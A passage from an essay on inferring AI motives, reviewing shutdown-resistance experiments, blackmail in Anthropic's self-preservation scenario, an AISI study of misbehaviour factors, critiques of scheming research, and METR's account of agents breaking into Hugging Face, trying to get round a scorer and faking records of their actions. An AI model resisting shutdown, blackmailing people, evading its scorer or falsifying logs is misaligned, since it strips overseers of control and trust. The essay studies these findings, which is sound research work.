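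| Threaten the task in another way, such as by deleting the problems | Depends on how clear the request is | Similar resistance | Little or no resistance |

The DeepMind team also ran the second test. All three models complied every time when the request came after they had submitted their answers. This is good evidence against a drive strong enough to override a clear instruction in this setting. It doesn't rule out a weaker drive that the instruction overrode, and the models may not have believed that anything was at stake. In a third of the runs where Gemini received no prior warning and failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge.

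These results are much less useful for telling whether a model resisted because it was confused or because resisting helped it finish the task. Explaining which instruction comes first will stop the resistance both in a model that couldn't tell and in one that understood the request but put the maths first until told otherwise. Gemini's reasoning in the failed runs, which mentioned the need to finish the task or save its progress, fits both explanations.

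Researchers also disagree about what would follow if a model resisted shutdown only as a means to complete its task. The DeepMind team sees a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm. Others reply that this is what they have been worried about, because a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. This idea is known as instrumental convergence.

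The main question is how well instructions can control the means a model uses. The problem looks manageable if one general instruction to respect the user's wishes is enough. But developers may have to foresee and forbid each harmful means separately, in which case an instruction about shutdown would prevent only resistance to shutdown. An experimenter could test this by giving the general instruction without mentioning shutdown and checking whether the model stops resisting.

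Thorstad gives four reasons not to draw broad conclusions from Palisade's results. The task involved no serious harm, it was a single task, most of the remaining resistance to shutdown came from one of the thirteen models, and clearer instructions could remove the resistance. The third reason is weaker than it looks, because it applies only when the researchers told the models to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, three of the most capable models resisted about nine times out of ten.

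An experiment by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic provides better evidence for a drive to survive. Thorstad describes how Claude 4 was given fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and then threatened to reveal the affair. In a variation, Lynch and colleagues removed the assigned goal and told the models that their replacement would have the same goals. Most models still used blackmail, which is hard to explain as a means to an assigned task. But while some models wrote in their reasoning that self-preservation was critical, others wrote that losing them would be bad for the company or that the information about the replacement might not be true. Lynch and colleagues suspected a combination of causes.

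### Varying twelve factors

How often a model misbehaves in one scenario is weak evidence about why it does so. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) therefore study what makes the rate rise or fall. Suppose a new model interferes with shutdown less often than an old one. It may care less about survival, or it may be more reluctant to interfere with any process that people have set up. An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by varying whether interfering would save the model.

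The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, built eleven scenarios in which a model could do something people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive can suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. They varied twelve factors independently. They call six of them strategic because these should matter to an agent that is choosing means to a goal:

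| Strategic | Non-strategic |
|---|---|
| Whether the model has a stated goal | Instructions not to misbehave |
| Whether its goal conflicts with people's | Instructions to act independently or ask people |
| Whether something threatens the model | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether misbehaving would achieve anything | Date of the scenario |
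| Whether its written reasoning is private | Names of the tags around its reasoning |

If p is the probability of misbehaviour, their statistical model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂),

where b is a starting level for each combination of model and scenario, and cᵢ is the effect of factor Fᵢ. Effects therefore multiply the odds. For example, an odds ratio of 1.5 raises a 10% rate to about 14%.

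They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. To measure the share of the explanation due to strategic factors, they compared how much each group of factors improved the fit to the data. If the strategic factors alone improve the fit by A, the non-strategic factors alone by B, and all twelve factors together by C, the strategic share is (A − B + C) / 2C. For example, improvements of 60, 50 and 100 give a share of 55%.

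Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the explained variation on average, and for between 30% and 70% in most of the 17 models with enough data. This split depends on which twelve factors the researchers chose, so the individual effects are more informative. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict with people's goals, telling it not to misbehave, and telling it to act independently or consult people. When a stated goal or a conflict had a clear effect, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time.

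Threats to the model had less consistent effects, which counts somewhat against a general drive to survive. It made little difference whether misbehaviour would achieve anything. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models weren't strongly guided by consequences and responded more to whatever stood out in the story. They add that this factor was often less noticeable than the others, and they don't know whether the models picked up on it.

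Strategic factors as a whole didn't become more or less important in more capable models. Some evidence suggested that more capable models were more sensitive to goal conflicts, especially recent Claude models. But much of this came from a scenario in which a user asked for an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. When there was a conflict, the models often asked the user for clarification before sending the email. This counted as misbehaviour because the email was urgent, but it could also be ordinary caution.

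Järviniemi and colleagues had to adjust their scenarios because the first versions produced almost no misbehaviour. But if researchers revise a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, and misbehaviour falls when they remove the threat, the threat may not have been the cause. Any change might have lowered the rate, because they had selected the original wording for its high rate. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. This makes comparisons between factors fairer, but the scenarios remain artificial, and some models wrote that they suspected a test.

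The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the experiment, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, concludes that earlier examples of misbehaviour were partly signs of genuine misalignment. This goes a little further than the paper, which avoids the word "misaligned" for the behaviour it measured because other explanations often fit as well. The paper's caution seems right, since a model facing a goal conflict may delete messages to pursue its own goal, or because the conflict draws its attention to the possibility of deleting them. The experiment measured how much the conflict mattered but didn't distinguish between these reasons.

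### Chimpanzees, actors and desserts

The experiment was partly a response to Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025). *Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, many researchers took such moments as evidence of grammar. Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it, and that Nim often just repeated signs until he got what he wanted.

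Summerfield and colleagues argue that much scheming research relies on anecdotes, lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in exaggerated terms. For example, one study of models cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, though a model might have just played badly.

Summerfield and colleagues apply the same criticism to shutdown experiments. A model that receives two conflicting instructions may waver between them, and if one instruction is to shut down, researchers can describe the wavering as an attempt to survive. They suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless subject, where nobody would call the wavering a threat to humanity. For example, a model told to recommend dessert A may waver in the same way if it also receives information that dessert B is better.

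A useful control would be to test whether models disobey instructions about an unrelated subject, such as desserts, as often as they disobey shutdown instructions. If they did, the disobedience wouldn't be specific to shutdown. It still wouldn't be safe, because a model that ignored a shutdown request out of confusion would keep running.

Summerfield and colleagues also compare a language model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. Observers who infer a model's character from a role the researchers wrote may make a mistake like the one psychologists saw in readers of assigned essays. The comparison has limits, because a model that plays a saboteur while it controls real software can do real damage.

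Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extend the criticism to a wider range of research that describes models in human terms. They distinguish three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does in a given setting. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour has harmful effects in realistic use. Causal evidence shows why the model does it, and requires researchers to change the suspected cause and rule out other explanations. In their view, researchers often use words such as "deception" that imply a cause when they have only observed behaviour.

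Some of their own tests show how fragile the measurements can be. They rescored the same model answers with different AI judges and slightly different cut-offs, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also tested detectors that use a model's internal activity to identify signs of deception. These often raised false alarms when the model was openly sarcastic or reciting a line it had been given.

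As a better example, they cite a 2024 study of why models refuse harmful requests, in which Arditi and others found a pattern of internal activity that seemed to produce refusals. When the researchers removed this pattern, the models stopped refusing, and their general abilities hardly changed. This is more convincing than finding a pattern that merely accompanies the behaviour, as the critic's estimates did in CoinRun.

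One reply to such criticism is that waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation long after the harms were apparent. Gupta and colleagues accept that behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring, incident reporting and further investigation. They object only to presenting uncertain evidence as settled. Another reply is that exploratory studies help researchers decide what to test. Gupta and colleagues agree, provided researchers label them as exploratory.

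### Inferring a language model's reward

A researcher could also treat a language model's replies as behaviour and use IRL to infer the reward behind them. Developers often fine-tune a model by rewarding good replies while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. If π₀ is the original model and training reaches its optimum, the fine-tuned model π gives reply y to prompt x with probability

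π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(βR(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Rearranging gives

R(x, y) = (1/β) log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + (1/β) log Z(x).

Suppose the original model answers a complaint politely half the time and rudely the other half, and the fine-tuned model answers it politely 88% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.88/0.12 is about 2, so with β = 1 the reward for the polite reply must have been about 2 higher than the reward for the rude one. The last term in the formula is the same for every reply to a prompt, so the observer can't tell whether both rewards were high or low. This leaves one unknown number per prompt, much as the theorems for rational agents left one per state.

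The observer also needs the original model. Someone who sees only the fine-tuned model can't tell whether the reward made it polite or it was already polite. Training also doesn't reach the exact optimum in practice.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz and colleagues (2024) applied IRL to language models trained to avoid toxic text. The best reward functions they recovered predicted human preferences more than 80% of the time, but they also found that more than one reward function could explain the models' behaviour. Two reward functions that each match human preferences on 80% of comparisons can disagree with each other on up to 40% of them.

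Even a perfect reconstruction would recover only the reward that explains how training changed the model's replies. In CoinRun, the developers knew the training reward exactly but didn't know that the agent would run past the coin.

### What a model writes about its reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives observers evidence that the robots and game-playing agents didn't provide. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies partly on such reasoning to explain why OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of the companies that build them, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how their scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

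The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to exploit a particular software flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had succeeded. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. METR's investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

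Much of the evidence for METR's conclusion comes from what the agents already knew. Well before the break-in, they had worked out how to generate the flags, so stealing flags would have gained them nothing. Many were also confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained illegitimately. Most of their joint work before the break-in went into ways round this check, such as altering the target software, the logs or the grading.

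The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI hadn't implemented the check. An observer who assumed they knew this would find their behaviour baffling, since they could simply have submitted the flags. As with the man who walked to a locked bookshop, their motive explains their behaviour only when combined with their false belief. The main evidence of what they believed is their messages and reasoning.

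It is less clear why individual agents worked for the group. METR attributes this to the agents' belief that the research would be broadly useful and a general inclination to help their "peers". Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances. This is weaker evidence of concern for the group when an agent had little left to lose, and agents acting as recruiters looked for such agents, including some that expected to be disqualified anyway.

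METR says the agents "seemed" to have this motive and doesn't give a probability. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the analysis to AI systems they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the record was missing. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the record of some of their actions, although every case METR found was a small-scale test.

A model's written reasoning is behaviour that an observer has to interpret, like the chess player's answer about whether she wanted to win. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. The hints often changed the models' answers, but the models mentioned relying on them in only 20–30% of cases.

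Suppose a model uses a hint half the time, mentions it in 25% of those cases and never mentions a hint it didn't use. If it mentions the hint, the observer can be sure that it used it. If it doesn't, the probability that it used the hint falls only from 50% to 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.5) ≈ 43%. A stated motive can therefore be much more informative than the absence of one. This asymmetry depends on models rarely stating motives they don't have, but a model that is playing a role may state false ones.

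The agents in METR's investigation wanted to fool the scorer, so they had some reason to mislead a reader of their transcripts. They tried to fake the record of their actions but showed little interest in changing their reasoning. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" If they believed that nobody would check their reasoning, they had less reason to distort it. METR isn't sure why they believed this, but suggests that OpenAI's policy of trying not to train models on their reasoning may have played a part.

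Written reasoning is more useful when researchers draw hypotheses from it and test them. The DeepMind team read in Gemini's reasoning that it was trying to finish its maths task, changed the instructions about that task, and saw the resistance disappear. A similar test for METR would have been to tell new agents that the scorer checked only the flag, but METR couldn't query the main model behind the break-in. Agents that cared only about their score should then submit the flag and stop, while agents that wanted to understand the scorer for its own sake would have a reason to keep going.
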